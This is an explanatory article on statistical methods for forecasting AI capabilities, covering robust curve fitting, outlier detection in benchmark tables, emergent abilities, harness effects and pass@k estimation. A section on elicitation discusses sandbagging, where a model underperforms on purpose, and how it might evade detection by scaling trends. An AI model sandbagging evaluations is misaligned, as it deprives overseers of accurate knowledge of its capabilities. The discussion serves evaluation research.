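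Trend filtering is weak at the ends of the range. Suppose a point in the middle of a straight line is 4 too high. A curve that passes through it needs slope changes of 4, −8 and 4, which cost 16λ₁. Calling it an outlier costs 4λ₂, which is cheaper as long as λ₂ is less than 4λ₁. If the last point is 4 too high, the curve needs only one slope change of 4, so the outlier explanation is cheaper only if λ₂ is less than λ₁. The method is therefore four times as willing to bend the curve for an error at the end as for one in the middle, and a forecaster who extends the last segment will then use the wrong slope. (A lasting change in trend also looks like a bend near the end, so the two are hard to tell apart.)

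### What the theorems promise

Mathematicians have worked out when this kind of separation must succeed. The most general result depends on the coherence μ, which measures how much the two kinds of component can resemble each other. For spikes and cosines, μ is the largest coefficient that a spike of height 1 can have, or √(2/n) at most. If the data contain no ordinary noise, and the number of waves and spikes together is less than

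(1 + 1/μ)/2

then no other combination is as sparse, and minimising the total size of the coefficients finds the right one.

With n = 16, the bound is 1.9, so the theorem covers only one component in total. The example above, with one wave and one spike, falls outside it, although the algorithm solved it. With n = 200, the bound is 5.5, which covers five components, such as a curve of three waves with two outliers. The bound grows with the square root of n, but the number of outliers typically grows in proportion to n. For a curve of three waves with 10% outliers, the condition fails at every n.

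The coherence bound is strict because it has to hold for the worst possible arrangement of spikes. Much stronger results are possible if the outliers occur at random places. *Reconstruction under outliers for Fourier-sparse functions* (Chen and De, 2019) covers sums of waves whose frequencies are unknown. *Robust polynomial regression up to the information theoretic limit* (Kane, Karmalkar and Price, 2017) covers polynomials of one variable, and *Outlier Robust Multivariate Polynomial Regression* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to several variables. All three papers let an adversary choose the outliers' values but not their locations, and all three tolerate any share of outliers below one half.

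| Work | Curve | Measurements needed, up to constants | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and De | k waves with frequencies up to F | About k² log F, at places the algorithm chooses | A constant times the noise bound |
| Kane and colleagues | Polynomial of degree d | d² at uniformly random places, or d log d if denser near the ends | Just over twice the noise bound |
| Arora and colleagues | Polynomial of degree d in each of two variables | About d⁴ at uniformly random places, or d² log d if denser near the ends | A constant times the noise bound |

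The noise bound here is the furthest a good measurement can be from the true curve. Kane and colleagues show that for quadratics, no method can reliably keep the error below 1.09 times this bound, even with unlimited data.

Their algorithm first fits a curve using a version of least absolute deviations. It then divides the range into intervals that get narrower towards the ends, takes the median residual in each, fits a polynomial to those medians, and adds that polynomial to the curve. Repeating the last steps a few times reduces the error to the guaranteed level. The proof requires that good points outnumber bad ones in every interval.

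That condition is hard to meet in forecasting. With ten intervals, each end interval covers only 2.4% of the range, so it would take about 120 evenly spread points to put an average of three in each end interval. On a chart of a dozen models, the last interval usually holds only the newest model, so the median there is just that model's value. Sampling more densely near the ends would help, but a forecaster can't choose when companies release models, and the largest training runs are the most expensive to repeat.

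Chen and De give a condition for least absolute deviations to work when the analyst already knows which functions make up the curve. For every non-zero curve h that those functions can form, the absolute values of h at the bad points must add up to less than those at the good points. In the five-point example, the curves are straight lines, and the one to check is h(x) = x − 1. Its absolute values at the four good points are 1, 0, 1 and 2, a total of 4. With the faulty point at x = 4, its absolute value there is 3, so the condition holds. At x = 10 it is 9, so the condition fails, and in the earlier calculation the fitted line passed through the faulty point.

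The assumption that outliers are placed at random is also doubtful. The five odd Chinchilla runs were the five with the fewest tokens per parameter, and an API bug or a time limit affects whole groups of models. If an opponent can choose where the outliers go, the tolerable share of outliers drops from one half to about 1/k for a sum of k waves. This is because such a sum can be close to zero except on a fraction 1/k of its range, and outliers there can hide it completely. For polynomials of degree d, the limit is of order 1/d².

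Arora and colleagues' result is relevant to scaling laws with two variables, such as model size and training data. Adding a second variable roughly squares the number of measurements required, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Scaling laws aren't polynomials, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. A five-parameter formula needs far less data than a general polynomial surface if the formula is right.

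None of these guarantees for polynomials extends past the data. A polynomial's error can be much larger outside the measured range than inside it, and the worst case is known exactly. If the measurements span four orders of magnitude in compute and the curve is a cubic in log compute, the error one order of magnitude beyond the data can be up to 9 times its maximum within the data, and two orders beyond, up to 26 times. For a straight line, the factors are only 1.5 and 2, which is a good reason to use the simplest curve that fits.

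### Splitting a table of scores

A single capability curve provides little evidence about whether its newest point is wrong, but the newest model usually has scores on many other benchmarks. These scores tend to rise and fall together, so they can be used to check one another.

Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on one benchmark, 20, 40 and 60 on a second, and 30, 60 and 90 on a third. In a table with one row per benchmark, each row is a multiple of the others, so every score is the product of one number for its model and one for its benchmark. Such a table has rank one. If someone records the 40 as 10, the other scores still imply 40 (for instance, 20 × 20/10), so the entry stands out with an error of −30.

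Robust principal component analysis applies the same idea to large tables. It splits the table A into a low-rank part L, which a few factors explain, and a sparse part S, which holds the gross errors. *Sparse plus low-rank matrix embedding with applications in cancer radiotherapy optimization* (2026) gives the basic form:

minimise rank(L) + λ‖S‖₀, subject to A = L + S

where ‖S‖₀ is the number of non-zero errors. This is hard to compute, so the usual method replaces the rank with the sum of L's singular values (the strengths of its factors) and the count with the total size of the errors. It is the same change as from a flat fee to a price per unit. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), Candès and colleagues proved in 2011 that the easier problem can recover both parts exactly, even if the rank grows almost in proportion to the size of the table.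 The basic form leaves no room for ordinary noise, so an analyst with real scores would also add a squared-error term.

Benchmark tables seem to have low rank. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In the table's largest blocks without missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. Their method, which fits two factors to the logits of the scores, predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026), three factors explained about 95% of a different table, built from head-to-head comparisons of models on several kinds of task.

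These results suggest how large an error must be to stand out. If prediction errors are roughly Gaussian, a median of 4.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7, so a cutoff of three standard deviations is about 20 points. That cutoff would catch the API fault that cut GLM-4.6's score on GPQA Diamond from around 80% to below 40%. It would miss most differences between harnesses, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos say can exceed 5 points.

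The theory also relies on assumptions that these tables don't meet. *Transformed ℓ₁ Regularizations for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2025) says that much of the existing analysis requires both the observed entries and the errors to be spread uniformly over the table, which may be unrealistic. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have scores for only 23.3% of their table, mostly for popular models on popular benchmarks, and the gaps aren't random because developers choose which scores to publish. When sources disagreed, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave priority to the developer's release post, which may be optimistic.

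Errors that affect a whole row or column don't look sparse. If every score on one benchmark is 5 points too high, the low-rank part can absorb the shift with at most one extra factor. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) studied 47 public models and found that training on test questions had raised their scores by similar amounts, with a few detectable exceptions. A method that detects isolated errors would find the exceptions but miss the general inflation. Similarly, a model with a faulty setup on every benchmark looks like a weaker model. *Robust Randomized Low-Rank Approximation with Row-Wise Outlier Detection* (2025) belongs to a branch of this work that detects entire bad rows, but such methods can only recognise a row that doesn't fit the common pattern.

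Bad entries can also distort the pattern used to detect them. *DualEval* (2026) tested this on tables of results for individual questions by deliberately corrupting some entries and then searching for unexpectedly good answers. The search worked best when the expected results came from a model fitted to the clean data. When the model was fitted to data that included the corrupted entries, the search still did better than chance but found fewer of them, because the model had partly fitted the errors. The weaker result is the relevant one in practice, since no clean table is available.

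Even a correctly identified outlier in a table of scores may be a real result. For example, a model may have an unusually high coding score because its developer trained it specifically for coding. An analyst can use the table to choose which score to re-run, and should use the new measurement to decide whether to keep the original.

### Uses on AI curves

Published capability forecasts seem to rarely use cosines, wavelets or trend filtering to separate outliers from AI curves, probably because most of the charts have so few points. People do use the simpler version, which alternates between fitting a formula and removing large residuals.

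In the clearest example, Ding and colleagues removed points with large modified z-scores, which is a form of hard thresholding. They sometimes followed this with a trimmed fit, which allows a fixed number of non-zero errors. They fitted each S-curve to the earlier part of a reinforcement-learning run, on average 71% of the points, and tested it on the rest. Some unstable runs didn't follow an S-curve, so they used the best observed score as the ceiling, which is a much less robust estimate because one lucky evaluation can set it. If a run has levelled off and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 evaluations will be about 1.9 points too high on average. This biases comparisons between stable and unstable runs in favour of the unstable ones.

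*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) uses a similar procedure to study how a model's performance changes as it has to follow more rules. It groups the data into bins, fits a curve, drops the outlying bins and refits until the number of dropped bins stops changing. Weighting each bin by 1/σ_i², where σ_i is its standard error, let a few very precise bins determine the curve. The paper instead uses 1/(σ_i² + τ²), where τ is the extra scatter around the curve that the standard errors don't explain. Leaving out τ assumes that the formula is exactly right, so if the true curve is slightly different, a very precise bin can distort the fit as much as an outlier. For GPT-4.1 mini, the slope is −0.56 ± 0.06 logits per doubling of the number of rules. An earlier version of the fit gave −0.27, which didn't agree with the individual bins.

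Training curves match the theory better, since they have many thousands of evenly spaced points. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, flags a loss spike wherever a standardised score exceeds 5. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 48% of the spikes came after the first 40% of training. An analyst who uses only the final loss of each run should therefore check that it doesn't fall inside a spike.

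Many researchers simply smooth the curve. *Spectral Reach* (2026) does this with an exponential moving average, but only to make its plots easier to read. In *How Noisy Is Too Noisy?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gherasa (2025) tested whether smoothing improves forecasts from LC-PFN. This small transformer learns from many existing learning curves how to continue a new one. The curves showed the accuracy of 24 standard machine-learning methods as the amount of training data increased. Gherasa added Gaussian noise to the early part of about 27,000 test curves and had the model predict the last 20 points.

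Without added noise, the average error was 3.7 percentage points. It rose to 7.6 when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 points, and to 20.7 when it had a standard deviation of 30. Gherasa then smoothed the inputs with

ŷ_t = 0.2y_t + 0.8ŷ_{t−1}

where ŷ_t is the smoothed value and y_t is the measurement. At the highest noise level, this reduced the error from 20.7 to 6.4 points. It fell further, to 5.3, when Gherasa also trained the model on curves with gradually increasing noise. Averaging 20 randomised predictions from the original model helped much less, with an error of 20.1.

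This is a large improvement for one line of code, and it makes sense because the moving average eventually reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a third. The average also lags about four measurements behind a steadily rising curve, but this does little harm on most learning curves because they are nearly flat by the end. On a capability trend that is still rising, the same lag would make every forecast too low.

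The thesis didn't test outliers, and it acknowledges that real training logs contain spikes that its Gaussian noise doesn't represent. A moving average spreads a spike out without removing it. If one measurement is 30 points too high, the smoothed curve jumps by 6 points and is still 2 points too high five measurements later. Replacing each value with the median of itself and its two neighbours would remove a lone spike completely. An analyst who expects spikes should do that, or estimate the o_i, before any averaging. The last measurement has no later neighbour, so this three-point median can't be computed there.

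## When do AI capabilities follow a smooth curve?

Smoothing, trend filtering and outlier detection all assume that the true curve is smooth, or at least that it rarely bends. If a capability really jumps, a robust fit may discard the first models that have it as outliers. The assumption is fairly safe for average loss but much less safe for the score on a single task.

### Why average loss is smooth

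Validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, can fall smoothly even if a model learns every skill abruptly. The loss is an average over a great many tokens, and predicting them takes many different skills, which the model may learn at different amounts of compute. With 10,000 equally important skills, learning each one accounts for 0.01% of the total fall in loss, too little to see on a chart. If the share of skills that the model still lacks shrinks as a power of compute, the loss above its floor follows the same power law.

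The steps become visible when there are few skills to learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the usual design for language models, to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The average loss had long plateaus followed by sharp drops, which came when the model learned which inputs mattered for one more output.

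A benchmark score is also an average, but over perhaps a few hundred questions that often need the same skill. When they do, accuracy jumps on many of them at once, and averaging doesn't smooth out the jump.

Average loss can also hide what matters for a task, because two models with the same loss may differ in which tokens they predict well. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a neural network to continue accuracy curves, using 256,000 separate token probabilities and the first 20% of each curve. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for logistic curves based on average loss. The comparison isn't quite fair to either method, because the logistic curves received the true future loss, which no forecaster has, but not the start of the curve they had to predict. A more telling result is that giving the average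 token probability to a network that already had the early accuracies made its forecasts worse on eight of ten standard benchmarks.

### How many tasks improve predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks. Gadre and colleagues had trained the models on several collections of web text. For each task, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against validation loss x and fitted

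error rate = ε − k e^(−γx)

by least squares. They then sorted the plots into six classes. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, a critique of the study, gives the number of tasks in each.

| Class | What accuracy does as loss improves | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises with little scatter | 18 |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or is too noisy to show a trend | 9 |
| Noisy | Rises with a lot of scatter | 7 |
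| Non-monotonic | Switches between rising and falling | 6 |
| Inverse | Falls | 4 |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | 2 |

Only 39% of the tasks were predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes this as a result about scaling with compute, but the horizontal axis was validation loss, and the curves can change with the text used to measure that loss. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, models trained on the C4 and RedPajama text collections followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher at any given loss. RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains little, so the RedPajama models probably had a lower loss on code without being any better at HellaSwag. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, changing the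 validation text reversed which training collection looked better.

Whether a task follows a smooth curve also depends on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared the same results with those of a second project, DataDecide, on ten tasks that both had used. To plot both sets of models on the same horizontal axis, they measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints (five model sizes, five training collections and eight points in training). They highlight three tasks on which the trends differed. CommonsenseQA was non-monotonic in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. MMLU rose in both, but with a different shape and different noise. BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) looked trendless in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss. The projects also differed in their prompts, the number of worked examples in them, and sometimes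 the number of answer choices.

A class therefore describes a task together with a test procedure and a range of models. Some of the nine trendless tasks, such as a law-school admission test and a set of maths problems, are hard exams on which small models may have been guessing. Larger models might still improve smoothly on them. One irregular plot may come from a faulty benchmark, because the software that tested the first project's models had wrong answer labels for SIQA, a test of social reasoning. Lourie and colleagues say they left SIQA out of their analyses, but Robertson's list of their 46 plots includes it as a noisy task.

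Krajewski and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about popular benchmarks. Their power law predicted ARC-Challenge scores in larger held-out models with an average error of 0.7 percentage points, although the benchmark is non-monotonic in the 46-task study. They used one training recipe, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed for this test, and fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance. Lourie and colleagues' data mixed training collections and included weak models. The two results are compatible, because a developer extending its own series of models is much more likely to see a smooth curve than someone comparing models from different sources.

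### Classes judged by eye

Robertson objects that nobody can reproduce the 39% figure without knowing how close to the curve a task must be to count as predictable. Lourie and colleagues gave no numerical threshold in the July 2025 version that he criticised. He asked OpenAI's o3 model to label the same 46 plots. It labelled only three tasks predictable when given a strict prompt, but 23, 24 and 30 (50 to 65%), by the count in his table, when given prompts closer to the paper's description.

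These labels are weak evidence about human judgement, despite the critique's title, because every rater was the same language model. The counts of 24 and 30 came from running one prompt twice. But his data do support a narrower version of the original claim. Sixteen of the tasks, including all the trendless and inverse ones, were not counted as predictable in the paper or in any of the four sets of labels. So about a third of the tasks had no usable trend by any of these standards, and the dispute is mainly about how much scatter to allow and whether a sudden rise counts as predictable. All three of the more lenient label sets counted both breakthrough tasks as predictable, since an S-curve fits them well.

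The version published in November 2025 added the informal definitions in the table above and an R² value for each fit, but still no cutoff. Lourie and colleagues reply that researchers might disagree about formal criteria too. Robertson suggests requiring an R² of at least 0.9. This would make the labels reproducible but not very meaningful, because R² also depends on how widely the scores spread. If scores follow a perfect line with a noise standard deviation of 2 points, R² is about 0.89 when they spread evenly over 20 points and about 0.34 when they spread evenly over 5, although the line is equally correct in both cases. A task whose scores stay flat would fail at any noise level, even though its next score is easy to predict. A better criterion is the size of the prediction error on larger models, compared with the noise.

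### Do all-or-nothing metrics create the jumps?

The argument about sudden gains began before the 46-task study. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that researchers couldn't predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. According to *Emergence* (2025), they listed 137 emergent abilities.

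In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric creates the apparent jumps in ability. Many benchmarks give no credit for a nearly correct answer. In their addition test, as described by Quanta Magazine, models improved gradually with size, getting more of the digits right.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result. The success rate is then

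s = p^20

| Per-step accuracy p | Success on the whole task s |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% |

Per-step accuracy rises in equal increments, but two thirds of the gain in the success rate comes from the last increment. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 81% adds 0.3 points to the success rate, while raising it from 95% to 96% adds 8.4 points. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because weak models may solve none of the tasks, which makes the early part of the curve look flat at zero.

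A fitter can undo this distortion by taking logarithms. If per-step accuracy follows −log p = A/C^α, where C is training compute, then

−log s = 20A/C^α

The all-or-nothing score follows the same power law with A multiplied by 20 and the exponent unchanged. This may partly explain why Krajewski and colleagues' power law in log accuracy works on several kinds of benchmark. Like the logit, the method fails for scores of zero. It also relies on the steps being independent, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than p^20.

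Even where the argument holds, the jump still matters in practice. Someone who wants to know whether a model can finish a 20-step cyberattack cares about the 36% overall success rate. Per-step accuracy is useful because it gives earlier warning.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 datasets. Accuracy on eight of the datasets improved from the start. On the other four, which included MMLU and GSM8K, it stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes had almost the same accuracy at the same loss. (The value of 2.2 applies to their training text and tokenizer, so it isn't a universal threshold.)

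Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability of the correct choice, showed the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. It also improved clearly past the threshold, but it had already been falling before that. Du and colleagues note that a lower Brier score doesn't always mean better performance. For example, a model that puts 100% on a random one of four choices has an expected Brier score of 1.5, and one that puts 25% on each has 0.75. The score halves, although both models perform at chance. A continuous metric can therefore show smooth progress in something other than the ability being tested.

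The curves in this study bend at the threshold and then climb gradually rather than jumping. A formula with a flat section could fit them, but only if the data extend past the bend.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on additions of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit additions. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average over seeds rose more gradually. The two groups also appeared under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer.

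Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of an existing 0.5-billion-parameter model in 80 random ways. They then trained it further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the runs split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its runs didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The split was also statistically significant in the continuous loss. A 1.5-billion-parameter model treated the same way scored at least about 25% in every run. The experiment shows that runs can diverge sharply in learning an answer format, but it is weaker evidence about abilities that models learn from scratch.

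Baherwani and colleagues avoid that weakness by using Pythia models trained from scratch, with the same five sizes and ten seeds per size as in the PolyPythias study. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two saved checkpoints, at a point in training that varied by seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters.

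They also traced the jump to attention heads, which control which earlier tokens a transformer draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it, they recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, though only in small models and on individual prompts. The jump came at slightly different times for different prompts, so a score averaged over many prompts will rise less sharply.

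The metric argument therefore explains some jumps and not others. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion.

Robust fitting can turn a gradual change into a jump when runs fall into two groups. Suppose a successful run scores 80%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% at five model sizes. The mean score rises in a straight line through 8, 24, 40, 56 and 72%, but the median over many runs is 0% at the first two sizes and 80% at the last two. A robust fit that follows the majority can show the same jump because it treats the other group as outliers. With only one run per size, as on most scaling charts, the analyst can't see that there are two groups.

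### Breaks, floors and ceilings

If a curve changes slope, the fitter can add the change to the formula. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) joins several power laws together smoothly. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the measured performance and x is compute or another measure of scale. On a plot of log(y − a) against log x, the slope is −c₀ well below the break at d and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. A small f makes the break sharp. Setting c₀ = 0 gives a flat section at the start, for models that are still guessing. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) observes that many curves start flat in this way, and that the simplest power-law formulas can't reproduce it.

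With one break, the formula has six parameters, and each further break adds three. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* acknowledges that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit proves little. The paper reports accurate extrapolations and says a few breaks are usually enough. Krajewski and colleagues compared the one-break formula with their two-parameter power law on larger models. The average error was 2.5 points for the one-break formula and 2.0 for the power law, and each did better on six of the 12 benchmarks.

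No fitted formula can reveal a sharp break beyond the data. With c₁ = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the break changes the power-law term by less than one part in a million at a tenth of the compute at which the break occurs. With the same c₁ and a more gradual break (f = 1), the change there is about 3%, which would be detectable in precise loss measurements but not in most benchmark scores.

Scores near the chance floor carry very little information about the curve. In one test, *Hinted Scaling Laws* fitted a logistic curve to the near-zero scores of two small Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a maths competition. The curve predicted a score of almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

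The paper's remedy is to show the model part of a worked solution, which makes the benchmark easier by a known amount. Accuracy rises smoothly with the share shown, even for models that score near zero without help. One formula then predicts accuracy from model scale and the share shown, and the forecast is its value when none of the solution is shown. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. But the method needs a correct written solution to every problem, which will be harder to get as benchmarks become more difficult.

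Leaving out near-chance runs is simpler, but choosing them by score can bias the fit. Suppose a run's true score is 4 points above chance, with a standard error of 2. It has a 31% chance of passing a 5-point cutoff like Krajewski and colleagues', and it passes only when noise raises its measured score. The runs that remain therefore make the low end of the curve look too high. A cutoff based on compute avoids this because noise in the score doesn't affect compute.

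Benchmark scores have to level off at the high end. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the scores developers can reach after further training a base model follow an S-curve in the log of its pre-training compute. The ceiling is hard to estimate from weak models' scores. For example, the curves 60/(1 + e^(−x)) and 100/(1 + 1.67e^(−x)) differ by less than 0.4 points until they reach about 7%, but at x = 3 they are at 57% and 92%.

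### Checks before trusting a smooth curve

Long blocks of residuals with the same sign suggest a wrong formula, but on a short series they can also arise by chance. With 12 points, six residuals of each sign, random order would produce three or fewer blocks only 1.3% of the time. With eight points, four of each sign, the probability is 11%, so the same result would be weak evidence of a wrong formula. A few points at the top of the range that all fall on the same side of the curve deserve attention even if none is an outlier alone.

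Checking a suspected jump takes more than one metric. Zhao recommends replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score where possible, separating questions by difficulty, and varying the prompts. He also suggests testing both with and without worked examples, since a model may be learning from the examples rather than using an ability it already had. If the jump disappears under a continuous metric, forecasters can predict that metric and convert the prediction to accuracy, but only if the metric tracks the ability. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, ranking seven weak models by their loss on reference solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was slightly less accurate than ranking them at random.

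Extra measurements are most useful near the jump. A steep S-curve and a sudden break look the same if you test only two models that differ tenfold in compute, but testing several sizes between them might show which it is. Saved checkpoints make this easy within one training run. Baherwani and colleagues located each jump by binary search, testing the middle checkpoint and then the middle of whichever half contained the change. This takes about eight tests for 154 checkpoints, but it assumes the model doesn't lose the ability again after gaining it.

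Repeating runs with new seeds takes more compute, but only this can show whether the results fall into two groups. If half of the runs at some size succeed, three seeds will all give the same result a quarter of the time, and ten seeds only 0.2% of the time. Using several seeds also improves the forecast. When one version of the hint method was fitted to the Delphi series of models, using several seeds at most compute budgets reduced the average error from 10.2 points to 3.3. If the runs form two groups, the fitter should model the share of successful runs and the score of a successful run separately, as Zhao and colleagues advise.

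## How are elicitation curves fitted when errors run in one direction?

Robust fitting finds a curve close to most of the measurements. This is sensible if measurements are as likely to be too high as too low, or if only a few are wrong. Measurements of a model's best performance often meet neither condition. Scores are lowered by weak prompts, missing tools, too little time and sandbagging (the model underperforming on purpose), and raised by cheating and graders that accept wrong answers.

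Suppose ten teams test the same model and report scores of 20, 25, 28, 30, 34, 36, 40, 58, 60 and 95%, and the team with 95% had a leaked answer key. The median, 35%, describes a typical team's setup. Someone who wants to know what the model can do needs the 60% score, but a robust fit would give it little weight because it is far from most of the others. The maximum is also wrong, because it comes from the team with the leaked key. The analyst needs the highest valid score but can't tell from the ten numbers alone which scores are valid.

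Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats elicitation as a way to find an upper bound on how well a model might do a task in deployment. Besides sandbagging, it lists two less sinister causes of low scores: a model may avoid tasks that seem harmful, or it may imitate a human's performance instead of doing its best. Fine-tuning on similar tasks can remove such behaviour, but only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training penalises it for this.

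A sandbagging model might also fall below the scaling trend, since it could only stay on a smooth curve if it knew how badly to perform. Redwood Research considers this weak evidence, because many capabilities are hard to predict from scale. If all the recent models underperform, the whole trend is too low and no point stands out.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules the model has to work out for itself. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. The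 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize, later found an even larger gap. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 on a semi-private set of games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

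| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard scores from low effort upwards look like the upper part of an S-curve. The gains shrink from 21 points to 16, 4.5 and 3.4, so a forecaster might put the ceiling at about 65%. The fit would be close, and the forecaster couldn't tell from its residuals that the same model could score 99.9% with different software.

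The choice of horizontal axis also matters. In the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning cost $49,791 and the run at max effort cost $26,098. Scores plotted against dollars mostly fall as spending rises.

ARC Prize reports both sets of scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A forecaster can use either, as long as every point on the chart comes from the same one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On the same harness, Astra's score was therefore eight times as high as Sol's, rather than 13 times.

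### Counting successes over repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more effort is to try again. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The formula requires n ≥ k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) credits the formula to earlier work. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is too low on average. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, it gives 0.41, while the unbiased formula gives 0.5.

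If the model can't solve a problem but the grader wrongly passes one of its ten attempts, pass@1 rises from 0 to 0.1. Pass@5 rises from 0 to 0.5, because half of the 252 possible sets of five attempts include the false success. In general, one false success on an unsolved problem adds k/n to pass@k. On a problem with five real successes, a sixth, false one would add only 0.004 to pass@5, so false successes inflate pass@5 most on the hardest problems.

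Over many attempts, false failures distort pass@k less than false passes do. If the grader rejects 20% of correct answers, the success rate per attempt falls by a fifth, and the model needs about 25% more attempts to reach the same pass@k. But if the grader passes 1% of wrong answers, an impossible problem has a 63% chance of being marked as solved within 100 attempts, and that chance approaches 100% with more attempts.

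The pattern reverses for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is more relevant to reliability. Its estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). One false success on an unsolved problem adds nothing when k is 2 or more, but one false failure in eight attempts can reduce pass^8 from 1 to 0.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, shows how far pass@8 and pass^8 can diverge. In one setting, a Gemini model fully passed 19 of 25 tasks (76%) at least once in eight attempts, but none all eight times. An Opus model fully passed 17 (68%) at least once and six (24%) all eight times. Gemini therefore leads on pass@8, while Opus leads on pass^8.

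### How success grows with attempts

For a single problem with success rate p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Averages over a benchmark often improve much more slowly, following the power law −log(pass@k) ≈ u/k^v. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the slower improvement to a small number of very hard problems.

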